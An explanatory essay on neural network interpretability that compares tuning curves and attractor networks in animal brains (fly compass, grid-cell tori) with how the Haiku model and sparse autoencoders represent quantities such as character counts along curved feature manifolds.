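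Tuning curves within one family need not have the same width either. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys comparing groups of dots, and found cells that each respond most to a certain number of dots. Cells that respond most to larger numbers have wider tuning curves, though the widths are about the same on a logarithmic scale. Haiku's character-count features similarly widen at higher counts.

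The widening fits the finding that people and animals can distinguish 5 dots from 6 more easily than 25 from 26. If the widths grow in proportion to the number $n$ and the preferred numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the density of cells falls as $1/n$. For one variable, information is proportional to the density divided by the width, so it falls as $1/n^2$, and the smallest possible typical error grows in proportion to $n$. The widening is also consistent with the cells representing a single variable, since their preferred numbers are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale.

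### One variable that the wiring maintains

Continuous attractor models offer an explanation for why a group of cells should behave as a unit, which none of the above explains. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves when something pushes it slightly away. In a continuous attractor, the resting states form an unbroken line or surface. A ball in a circular trench behaves this way, because it rolls back to the floor after a push up the side but can rest anywhere along the trench.

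To build such a trench from cells for headings, arrange the cells in a ring by preferred heading and let each one excite its neighbours and inhibit the rest. The ring then settles into a single bump of activity, which can sit anywhere. In the simplest version, the connection between cells $j$ and $k$ is

$$W_{jk} = J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j - \theta_k),$$

where $J_I$ sets the inhibition and $J_E$ the part that depends on heading. Only the difference between the two preferred headings matters, so one pattern of weights, moved round the ring, describes every cell. This property is a form of equivariance: shifting the input shifts the whole response in the same way. The long list of detectors therefore reduces to one rule about connections and one number, the position of the bump.

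The arrangement also corrects errors. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) explains that in a network of $N$ cells with a $K$-dimensional attractor, the connections remove most random noise, leaving a fraction of about $\sqrt{K/N}$. The remaining noise pushes the state along the attractor, where nothing opposes it, so the stored value slowly drifts.

A low-dimensional shape in recorded activity isn't enough to show that such a network exists. Khona and Fiete point out that if an animal's behaviour is simple, the activity may be low-dimensional only because the input is. One-way connections from an input area to the recorded cells can also produce a low-dimensional shape and even filter out disturbances. They consider it essential to test whether the cells keep the same relations to one another when the input changes or disappears, including during sleep.

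Head-direction cells fire when an animal's head points a certain way. While a rat is awake, north and south cells might not fire together simply because its head never points both ways at once. Sleep is useful for ruling out this explanation because the head stays still and the senses provide little input. If cells with similar preferred headings still fire together and cells with opposite ones still don't, the constraint must come from inside the brain. Khona and Fiete report that the activity of these cells in rodents lies on the same one-dimensional ring during waking and REM sleep, and that it returns to the ring after natural disturbances. They call this arguably the most direct evidence of a continuous attractor in the brain.

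The evidence for a continuous attractor is less clear in the orientation cells of the visual cortex. They respond later to illusory edges than to real ones, which suggests that the illusory responses come from other brain areas, and an attractor might also be too slow for vision. The relations between place cells change when an animal moves to a different environment and do not persist through long sleep. In the motor cortex, recent experiments suggest that input from the thalamus drives activity during skilled movements. Khona and Fiete do not consider any of the three an established continuous attractor, although recordings from all three show orderly tuning curves. Place cells are therefore a good analogy for how Haiku's features tile a range, but they don't show well how a network might hold its state on a curve.

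### The fly's compass

The clearest view of a ring's wiring comes from the fruit fly. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) fixed flies' heads in place while the flies walked on a ball in virtual reality. They imaged calcium, which tracks neural activity, in cells whose branches tile the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. A bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned, even in darkness, and stayed still when the fly stopped. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* takes from their work a bump width of about 82 degrees, measured with a single bright bar in view. That is nearly four of the sixteen wedges into which anatomists divide the structure.

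To keep track of heading in the dark, the fly must convert turning speed into a position on the ring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) traced this conversion to a second population of cells, which receive the bump from the compass cells and send it back shifted slightly clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on which side of the brain they are on. During a turn, one side becomes more active and moves the bump around the ring. In ten flies, the difference in activity between the two sides had an average correlation of 0.65 with turning speed, and blocking the output of the shifting cells disrupted the compass. *A neuronal circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi and colleagues, 2017) independently described clockwise- and anticlockwise-shifting neurons.

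*In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (Simons Foundation, 2017) reports that when Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate a second bump elsewhere on the ring, the original one died away. Independent detectors could have signaled two headings at once. The result fits closely with an attractor model, in which inhibition across the ring allows only one bump.

The fly also complicates the distinction between discrete and continuous codes. Theorists had expected a ring with so few cells to have a trench with a handful of low points. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024), Noorman, Hulse and colleagues list the signs of such a trench: the bump would drift to the same few headings whenever the fly stopped, fail to move during slow turns, and move at uneven speeds during fast ones. They did not find these signs in several of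 the flies they tested walking in darkness, although accuracy varied from fly to fly.

They then showed mathematically how a small ring can avoid the problem. A ring of $N$ cells has $N - 3$ values of the excitation $J_E$ for which the trench is perfectly flat. For six cells, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4. At the intermediate values the researchers tested, such as 6 and 3, the bump slid into discrete positions. The precision of a small ring makes it sensitive to noise and to slight errors in its tuning. But since even a small ring can have a perfectly flat trench, the number of detectors does not determine whether they represent a continuous variable.

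### A torus that survives sleep

Grid cells provide the best evidence in two dimensions. A grid cell fires at many places in a room, arranged in a repeating triangular pattern. Cells with the same spacing and orientation form a module, and their patterns are shifted copies of one another. If a rat walks one full period in any of the pattern's directions, the module returns to its starting state. Because the module's states repeat in two directions, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, like the world of a video game in which a character who walks off one edge of the screen reappears at the opposite edge.

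Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape, a torus, in recorded activity. They implanted silicon probes in three rats, recorded 7,671 single units and identified six modules of grid cells among them. The rats searched for food in an open square, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a box. For each module, the team reduced the activity to six principal components and then applied persistent cohomology, a method that grows a ball around every data point and records which holes last longest as the balls merge. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity.

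All six modules had exactly this combination in the open square, and the holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The torus remained on the wagon-wheel track, even though the grid patterns of individual cells became distorted there. Each cell kept roughly the same position on the torus in both environments, shifting by about 32 degrees on average, compared with 136 degrees for shuffled cells. In five of the six modules, position on the torus was more informative about a cell's firing in the open square than the rat's actual location was.

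The torus also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module had no torus in either stage, perhaps because it contained only 72 usable cells. Another had no torus in slow-wave sleep until the researchers restricted the analysis to the 69 cells that fire in bursts. This makes the second exception less worrying, but they chose the subset after the first analysis found no torus.

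The torus can't simply come from the shape of the space the rat walks through, because that space is a flat floor. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* adds evidence from head-fixed mice running on a wheel. Their movement had only one dimension, yet their grid cell activity still formed a two-dimensional torus. Gardner and colleagues argue that only attractor models predict a torus that persists while place cell activity reorganizes, although one-way connections may also contribute.

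*The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that neural oscillations play a key role in whether the torus appears. The torus seen in the data may therefore depend partly on rhythms in the population as well as on the pattern of connections. Shifting impulses by about 100 milliseconds made little difference to the torus.

### Cells that respond to combinations

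Many cells respond to more than one variable and so do not belong to a single family. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The fly's shifting cells respond to both heading and turning speed, because a signal that contained only the speed could not move the bump from its current position. In the rats, 188 of the 847 grid cells that Gardner and colleagues classified also depended on head direction. Mixed selectivity is a standing objection to interpreting the brain one cell at a time.

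The objection is strongest in the prefrontal cortex. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found that many prefrontal cells in monkeys doing a memory task responded to combinations of what the monkeys had seen and which test they faced. The population activity had more dimensions than it would have if each cell responded to a single variable, and it had fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes than when they were correct. The mixtures were apparently useful, since they let a later cell pick out many combinations with a weighted sum.

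Mixtures also make tuning curves unreliable as labels. One of the fly's shifting cells might respond strongly to one heading during right turns and barely at all during left turns. Averaging over both would give a clean heading curve that hides the cell's dependence on turn direction. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem at first by leaving out cells that also depend on head direction, partly because those cells might distort the torus. The clean torus is therefore a property of the cells they selected. The same problem affects the position features in Haiku that respond only in wide text or near the end of a line, because a plot of activation against character count averages over line width.

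### What does not carry over to language models

The brain cells in these studies are physical parts of the animal, and later cells receive their responses, so the width of those responses limits what the later cells can compute. Dictionary features, by contrast, are the product of a fitted tool, and a model's later layers receive the whole activation vector whatever dictionary anyone fits to it. Zhang and Sejnowski's rule therefore cannot explain why Haiku has ten position features instead of twenty.

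The noise also differs from the random firing of neurons. Running a language model twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The five-character error of the Haiku probes comes from variation between texts and from the limits of the probes, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Researchers could still calculate Fisher information by treating the variation between texts as noise, but the result would depend on which texts they chose, and it wouldn't show that the model developed its curve to cope with random firing.

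Attractor models depend on circulating activity, which gives a disturbed state time to return. A transformer passes a token's activations through each layer only once, and it has nothing like sleep. The closest counterpart to the sleep test is checking whether the same features keep the same order and spacing in different kinds of text, such as code, letters and tables. If they did, that would not be evidence of an attractor, because a fixed sequence of layers could produce the same curve every time.

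Researchers can intervene far more precisely in artificial networks than in brains. Kim and colleagues could activate a patch of the fly's ring with light, but they could not set every cell to the exact value it would have at another heading. The Anthropic team did the equivalent when it substituted character counts in Haiku. Khona and Fiete expect artificial networks to help explain how attractors combine with other mechanisms, because researchers can train the networks on complex tasks and then examine them completely.

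## Do the narrow features belong to the model or to the tool?

Haiku's ten character-count features are entries in a dictionary that researchers fitted after the model was trained. Another dictionary might have six such entries or thirty. Sparse dictionary methods tend to cut a smooth curve into pieces even when the model has no such pieces, and the number of pieces depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty. The number of narrow features is therefore weak evidence about how many separate things a model represents. Researchers can often recover the curve by regrouping the pieces or by looking for it directly in the activations.

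### Why sparsity favours local pieces

SAE training adds a sparsity penalty to the squared reconstruction error. In the standard form, the penalty is $\lambda\sum_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If the activations contain only the clock circle, with radius 1, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to reconstruct every time exactly. They come in opposite pairs because strengths can't be negative. At half past one, the SAE needs 0.71 of "up" and 0.71 of "right", a total of 1.41. With twelve directions, one per hour, it can use 0.52 of "one" and 0.52 of "two" instead, a total of 1.04. The total is lower because the hour directions are closer to the direction of half past one, so less of their strength cancels out.

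The table gives averages over all times of day. Its last column is for TopK SAEs, which limit how many features can be active on each input (here, one) instead of penalizing how strongly features activate.

| Directions on the circle | Total strength for exact reconstruction | Squared error with one active direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

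Extra directions help on both measures, though by less each time. If two directions can be active at once, four are enough for perfect reconstruction, and a TopK SAE gains nothing from more. The incentive to tile therefore depends on how tight the sparsity limit is. In a real model, many features are active on the same token and share the limit, so using fewer on one curve leaves more for everything else. Haiku's character-count curve bends through six dimensions. A fixed basis would need about six active features at most counts, while the crosscoder usually has two. Its other eight features make the dictionary larger but add nothing to the sparsity penalty while inactive.

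These figures assume ideal strengths, which a single ReLU layer can only approximate, but the effect also appears in trained SAEs. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE with two dictionary entries and another with ten on points from a circle. The smaller SAE had to use both entries on every point. In the larger one, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active on each input. Turning all ten directions by a few degrees would have worked equally well, so two training runs on the same model can put the tiles in different places.

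The same incentive helps explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature. Sometimes the narrow features are real categories, as when "dog" splits into breeds. On a curve, the splitting has no natural stopping point, because a larger dictionary can divide hours into half hours and half hours into quarter hours. A researcher who sees only that a feature has split cannot tell whether the new features are real categories or segments of a curve.

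### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues turn this intuition into a theory. They assume that an activation is an additive mixture of manifolds,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of manifolds active on a token, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ converts that position into a vector. A token might combine a position on the weekday circle with one on the character-count curve. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual picture of features as directions. The researchers do not claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

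An SAE can represent one of these manifolds in three ways. In capture, the same small group of directions reconstructs every point on the manifold. This group has at most as many directions as the manifold has embedding dimensions. In shattering, each direction is active on its own stretch of the manifold, with little overlap between them. In dilution, several redundant directions are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group reconstructs all of it. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, and reconstruction error can be low in either case.

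Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. It has four conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat subspace of $k$ dimensions.
2. The dictionary contains $k$ directions that span exactly that subspace.
3. Every pair of dictionary directions has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value.
4. The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most some small value.

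An idealized sparse procedure then captures the manifold with an error proportional to that value. The third condition is demanding, with a limit of 1/3 for a circle. For a six-dimensional curve such as Haiku's, the limit is 1/11, so all the directions must be within about five degrees of perpendicular. The twelve hour directions are far over the limit, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.87. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a dictionary that has already tiled a curve. The idealized procedure also chooses its directions one at a time and can give them negative strengths, whereas an SAE uses a trained encoder and only positive strengths. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary can capture the manifold, but not that training will produce one.

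Some autoencoders use points instead of directions as dictionary entries, and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this method cannot separate manifolds that appear together, although it may seem a better match for a single curve. If every token has both a weekday and a character count, each stored point must represent a combination, such as "Tuesday, 42 characters". Seven weekdays and ten ranges of the count would need 70 points, whereas 17 directions could be enough, and none of the points would lie on either curve by itself.

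### What trained autoencoders do

To see which of the three outcomes occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial activations with known structure. They made six versions each of eight types of manifold (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of positions on four randomly chosen manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 active entries per point.

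They measured capture by keeping only the few directions that best explain a manifold and checking how much of its variation remained. The score was highest with about four active entries. When fewer were active, unrelated manifolds shared entries, and when more were active, some were redundant and each lost its specificity.

The peak is surprisingly low. Four of these manifolds have about ten embedding dimensions between them, but four active entries give each manifold only one on average, which is enough to strictly capture only a line segment. In a separate analysis of which entries are active together, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active entries, closer to what the dimensions suggest. The test is also easier than a real model in one respect, because the embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, and the space has just enough room to keep them all apart.

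Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five architectures, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries. The manifolds included temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. Reconstruction of these manifolds kept improving as more entries were added, and levelled off only well past the number of embedding dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. However, the published curve averages over manifolds and architectures, so some combinations could be closer to capture. The architectures do divide the space differently. On the weekday manifold, TopK SAEs separate the days by angle, while standard SAEs use straight cuts.

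A single tuning curve can mislead when the features represent years. Most of the SAEs have some features that respond to the year's final digit, and so are active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Someone who examined only the feature that is active for 1967, 1977 and 1987 might label it "the digit 7" and never connect it to a curve. This code needs few features, since ten for the digit and twenty for the decade could identify any of 200 years. It also fits the shape of the activations, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as a helix. If the helix makes one turn every ten years, position around the turn gives the digit and height gives the decade. But the tuning curves alone cannot establish whether the model separates digit and decade or only the SAE does.

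### When tiling crowds out rarer features

Tiling would be a minor nuisance if dictionaries had entries to spare. The worry is that a larger dictionary might keep refining a common curve instead of finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. Suppose that feature $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and that $n_i$ dictionary entries serve it. If every entry serves only one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the total loss is

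$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it is active and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. The researchers acknowledge that neither assumption holds exactly in real SAEs.

For an ordinary on-off feature, the first entry removes nearly all the loss and a second adds nothing, so the best dictionary gives one entry to each of the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, each new entry might reduce the loss a little, with the loss falling as $n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ entries. Suppose a manifold appears on 1% of tokens and has a $\beta$ of 0.05. An on-off feature that appears on one token in a million gets no entry until the manifold has about 370, because until then another entry for the manifold reduces the total loss more.

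The overall outcome also depends on how quickly features become rarer. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were on-off features, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

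Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way, because both exponents are hard to measure. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues took several Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, and ranked the entries of each by how often they are active. Frequency fell with rank, with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. Tiling would also distort the frequencies. Another estimate, which they call highly speculative, is based on the rate at which language models improve with size and gives $\alpha$ values of 0.07 and 0.34.

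The estimates of $\beta$ come from SAEs trained on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the SAEs could use at least 10,000 entries before the loss levelled off. A $\beta$ this small would cause problems even with the lower estimate of $\alpha$. But when the activations also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about two entries per dimension, just enough for one entry in each direction along every axis.

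The clock detectors from earlier show why tiling is difficult when activations vary in length. Each detector subtracts 0.8 from its reading, which leaves two or three detectors active for an activation of length 1. At length 2, an activation at twelve o'clock sets off five detectors, from ten to two, and at length 0.5 no detector is active. A fixed threshold can't keep the tiles narrow at every length, whereas four directions without thresholds work at all of them. Real features seem to vary in length too. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of GPT-2's weekday circle changes with the intensity of the feature, so the full shape is more like a cone.

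Fine tiling should also produce neighbouring dictionary entries that point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found no large fraction of such pairs in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 entries had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where the researchers examined these neighbours, all of them were dead, meaning that they were never active in 250 million tokens. Many of the live entries respond to single digits or letters, which might be the remains of an abandoned tiling. In an image model, a larger share of entries had close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

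The evidence leans against the pathological case but doesn't rule it out. The dilution in Llama-3.1-8B shows that some tiling can still occur when intensity varies, since the SAEs there use more entries than a basis would need. But extra entries on a handful of selected manifolds need not take up much of a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. Line position is a very common quantity in wrapped text, yet Haiku has only ten clear features for it in a dictionary of 10 million. If curves absorbed most new entries, we might expect far more.

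### Regrouping the pieces

If the features that tile a curve are scattered through a dictionary, one approach is to group entries that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues did this and then tested whether each group formed an irreducible feature. By their criterion, a feature is reducible if some choice of axes divides it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or the feature splits into two cases that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions because $b$ is constant in it.

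Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one part tells you about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. A good candidate has a high separability index, meaning its coordinates stay dependent however they are rotated, and a low mixture index, meaning its points do not bunch along a line.

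They applied the method to about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, divided into 1,000 clusters. They inspected roughly 500 clusters by hand and present three as clearly interpretable circles: weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all the clusters on a combination of the two scores. The scores therefore help narrow the search, but identifying interpretable curves still requires human inspection. In Mistral 7B, they examined about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and again found weekdays and months, but no other obviously interesting feature that was clearly irreducible.

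The yield may be low because there are few such features, because the researchers failed to interpret some of them, or because the clustering is too weak. The scores also apply only to two-dimensional planes, so they could miss shapes that need more dimensions. The method doesn't require anyone to name a quantity in advance, but it does require a similarity threshold, which merges everything into one cluster if it is too low and leaves every feature on its own if it is too high.

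Similarity of direction can also be the wrong thing to measure. In capture, the directions that span a manifold may be perpendicular. In a coarse tiling, even neighbours may have little in common, as with four detectors placed at twelve, three, six and nine o'clock. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features by when they are active. They record each feature as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

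$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between two features after allowing for all the others, and is zero if they are independent given the rest. Without this correction, two features could seem directly related only because both are common in the same kind of text. The features of one manifold have positive couplings in capture, because they are active together, and negative couplings in shattering, where, for example, the Monday feature is off when the Tuesday feature is on. An algorithm can therefore group features with strong couplings of either sign.

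The direct comparison with cosine similarity used only three features from each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well as the couplings. The result supports grouping features by their activity instead of their direction, but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model over the simpler measure.

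Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Its main weakness is that it works best when couplings within a group share a sign, whereas dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in real SAEs, produces a mixture of signs. Features that respond to several quantities also link groups that should be separate. The researchers present the method as a workaround until better tools exist.

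Bilinear autoencoders, described in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), are designed to avoid cutting up the curve. An ordinary SAE feature takes one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, while a bilinear autoencoder uses quadratic features, which can include products of those coordinates. On the clock circle, $x^2 + y^2$ equals 1 at every hour, so one quadratic feature can detect the entire circle. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-dimensional shapes are very common in activations and that combining quadratic features reduces reconstruction error in language models. The method doesn't require labels or a shape specified in advance. But a feature such as $x^2 + y^2$ shows only that a time is present, and someone still has to find where on the circle the activation lies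 and what that position means.

### Starting from a known quantity

When researchers already know which quantity interests them, they can search for its curve without an SAE. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, test a list of candidate shapes. Each shape specifies how far apart any two labelled values should be. Suppose that dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. On a circle, two dates separated by $\delta$ should be

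$$d = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big)$$

apart. The start and the middle of the year are then 2 apart, at opposite ends of a diameter, while the start and the end of the year coincide. On a line, the start and the end would be the furthest apart of all.

For each shape, the method finds the linear projection of the activations whose distances best match the specified ones. It then measures the mismatch, called stress, on held-out data. The shape with the lowest stress is the best candidate. This lets researchers compare shapes numerically, whereas with PCA they have to judge a plot by eye. Because the stress values are often very close, Tiblias and colleagues repeated the fits on different subsets of the data and chose a best shape only if the difference was statistically significant.

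The method can only compare the shapes that someone gives it. The seven in the study include lines, circles, semicircles and clusters, but not helices. For a quantity like the year, where features for the final digit suggest a repeating component, the best-fitting shape might be only a partial description.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the need to guess a shape. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as a song's release year. Modell's probe also chooses the target. It searches for the smooth function $f$ of the year that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best, then for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a circle, the first two functions would be something like a sine and a cosine. In a second stage, it finds the direction $u_k$ in activation space that goes with each function $f_k$,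 and the curve is

$$\phi(z) = \sum_k u_k f_k(z),$$

where $z$ is the value of the quantity.

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and of 17,381 places in the United States. Some of the functions it found were easier to predict from the activations than the release date or coordinates. A standard probe would have missed them because it tests only for the quantity the researcher specifies. Steering along the curve for time also changed the release years the model gave, so the model uses at least part of that curve.

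The probe needs a label for every example, and it assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates may not be independent in this way. If the older works in the data are more often books and the newer ones more often songs, part of what looks like a curve for time could be a difference between media. The probe also assumes that the vectors for different properties add up. As Shi and colleagues point out, even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable, so showing that the model uses a well-fitting curve requires an intervention.

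### What stays the same when the dictionary changes

Modell's results also show how narrow features can come from a choice of axes. The functions that the probe first finds extend over the whole range of years or places. Modell then rotated them to make each one as close to zero as possible for most values. After rotation, the five functions for time separated the decades, and many of the 32 functions for place were concentrated on individual states. The rotation did not change the curve or the surface. A researcher who saw only the rotated version might have reported a family of decade detectors and another of state detectors.

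Comparisons between dictionaries give a similar result. When Bhalla and colleagues matched the features of different SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama, the individual directions agreed only weakly. But the SAEs' patterns of activity agreed strongly when compared only on points from a particular manifold. Dooms and colleagues report that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recover the same subspace from different dictionary entries. The position and shape of the curve therefore seem to belong to the model, while the number of pieces and the boundaries between them depend partly on the tool. The same is true of Haiku's ten features, whose curve the Anthropic team also found by averaging activations without a dictionary.

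Neurons and attention heads, by contrast, are parts of the model itself. Unlike the residual stream, an MLP layer has a special set of axes, because each neuron passes its own weighted sum through a nonlinear function, and mixing the neurons before that step would generally change the output. Researchers can therefore plot a neuron's tuning curve without fitting a dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which probes limited to a few neurons found single neurons in Pythia models that detect French text or program code. The plot still depends on the texts the researchers choose, and a neuron may respond to several quantities at once. But if a group of neurons covers a range in overlapping stretches, as some neurons involved in arithmetic do, the division into stretches is part of how the model computes.

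Haiku has both kinds of tiling. Its position features come from the crosscoder, while the model's training produced its boundary heads, each of which is most informative over a different range of remaining characters. A crosscoder with twice as many entries might split the ten position features into twenty, but Haiku's boundary heads and their offsets would stay the same.

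## Why would a network bend a quantity into a curve?

Haiku could have stored its character count more simply, as distance along one direction or as a separate direction for every count. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between the two, because it keeps many values distinguishable without using many dimensions. Other researchers trace such curves to the statistics of text, in which months or years that are close in time tend to appear together. The two explanations share most of their mathematics, but only the first implies that the curve is useful to the model.

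### Too many values for one dimension

If a model stored the counts from 1 to 150 along a single direction, neighbouring counts would have to be some minimum distance apart to keep noise from blurring them together. The vector for 150 would then have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A transformer works poorly with such a range because it rescales activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. After rescaling, only direction matters, and a straight line of any length spans at most 180 degrees of direction, so neighbouring counts would be at most 1.2 degrees apart on average.

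Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would solve this problem, but it would use 150 dimensions. It would also place 42 as far from 43 as from 142, so a slightly wrong estimate would do as much harm as a very wrong one.

On a circle, the 150 counts would be 2.4 degrees apart. Suppose instead that the model has six dimensions, arranged as three planes, and the count goes round once in the first plane, twice in the second and three times in the third. If the vectors keep the same overall length, neighbouring counts are about 5.2 degrees apart. The faster turns make the curve longer and more bent, which spaces the values further apart.

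Gurnee and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 100 points on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others, and the last point counts as a neighbour of the first. The points settle into a rippled loop, which bends more if the sphere has more dimensions or the zone of attraction is narrower. In three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reports similar shapes for colours, dates and years. The simulation makes ripples plausible wherever nearby values must be similar and distant ones different. But the researchers chose the forces, so the simulation doesn't show whether training exerts similar ones.

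### Where ringing comes from

The ringing in Haiku's probes follows from the same squeeze, and we can derive it from a small example with twelve points on a cycle. We want each point to have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbour and 0 to the rest.

Each row of this twelve-by-twelve similarity table is the row above moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table, the patterns that it only rescales, are Fourier modes: sines and cosines that go round the cycle a whole number of times, $m$. To see why, apply the table to a cosine. It adds half the value at each neighbour to the value at the point itself, and

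$$\tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\delta)+\cos\alpha+\tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\delta)=(1+\cos\delta)\cos\alpha.$$

One step along the cycle is an angle of $\delta = \pi m/6$, so the scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is

$$\lambda_m = 1+\cos(\pi m/6).$$

The eigenvalues for $m$ from 0 to 6 are 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0. The constant pattern ($m=0$) takes one dimension, and each $m$ from 1 to 5 takes two, one for the sine and one for the cosine. With only five dimensions available, the best approximation keeps the five largest eigenvalues, which belong to $m=0$, 1 and 2. The similarity of two points $d$ steps apart is then

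$$s(d)=\tfrac{1}{12}\big[2+3.73\cos(\pi d/6)+3\cos(\pi d/3)\big].$$

The table compares this result with the intended similarities and with the best that three or seven dimensions can do.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 dimensions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| 5 dimensions | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
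| 7 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

In three dimensions, the similarity falls steadily all the way round, but neighbours are hard to tell apart. Five dimensions separate them better, but the similarity then dips below zero and rises again on the far side. A narrow peak needs high frequencies, and cutting some of them off causes oscillations, as it does in an audio signal. Gurnee and colleagues got the same effect by squeezing 150 vectors into five dimensions. In Haiku, the similarity peaks become narrower and the oscillations larger over the first four layers, as this account predicts.

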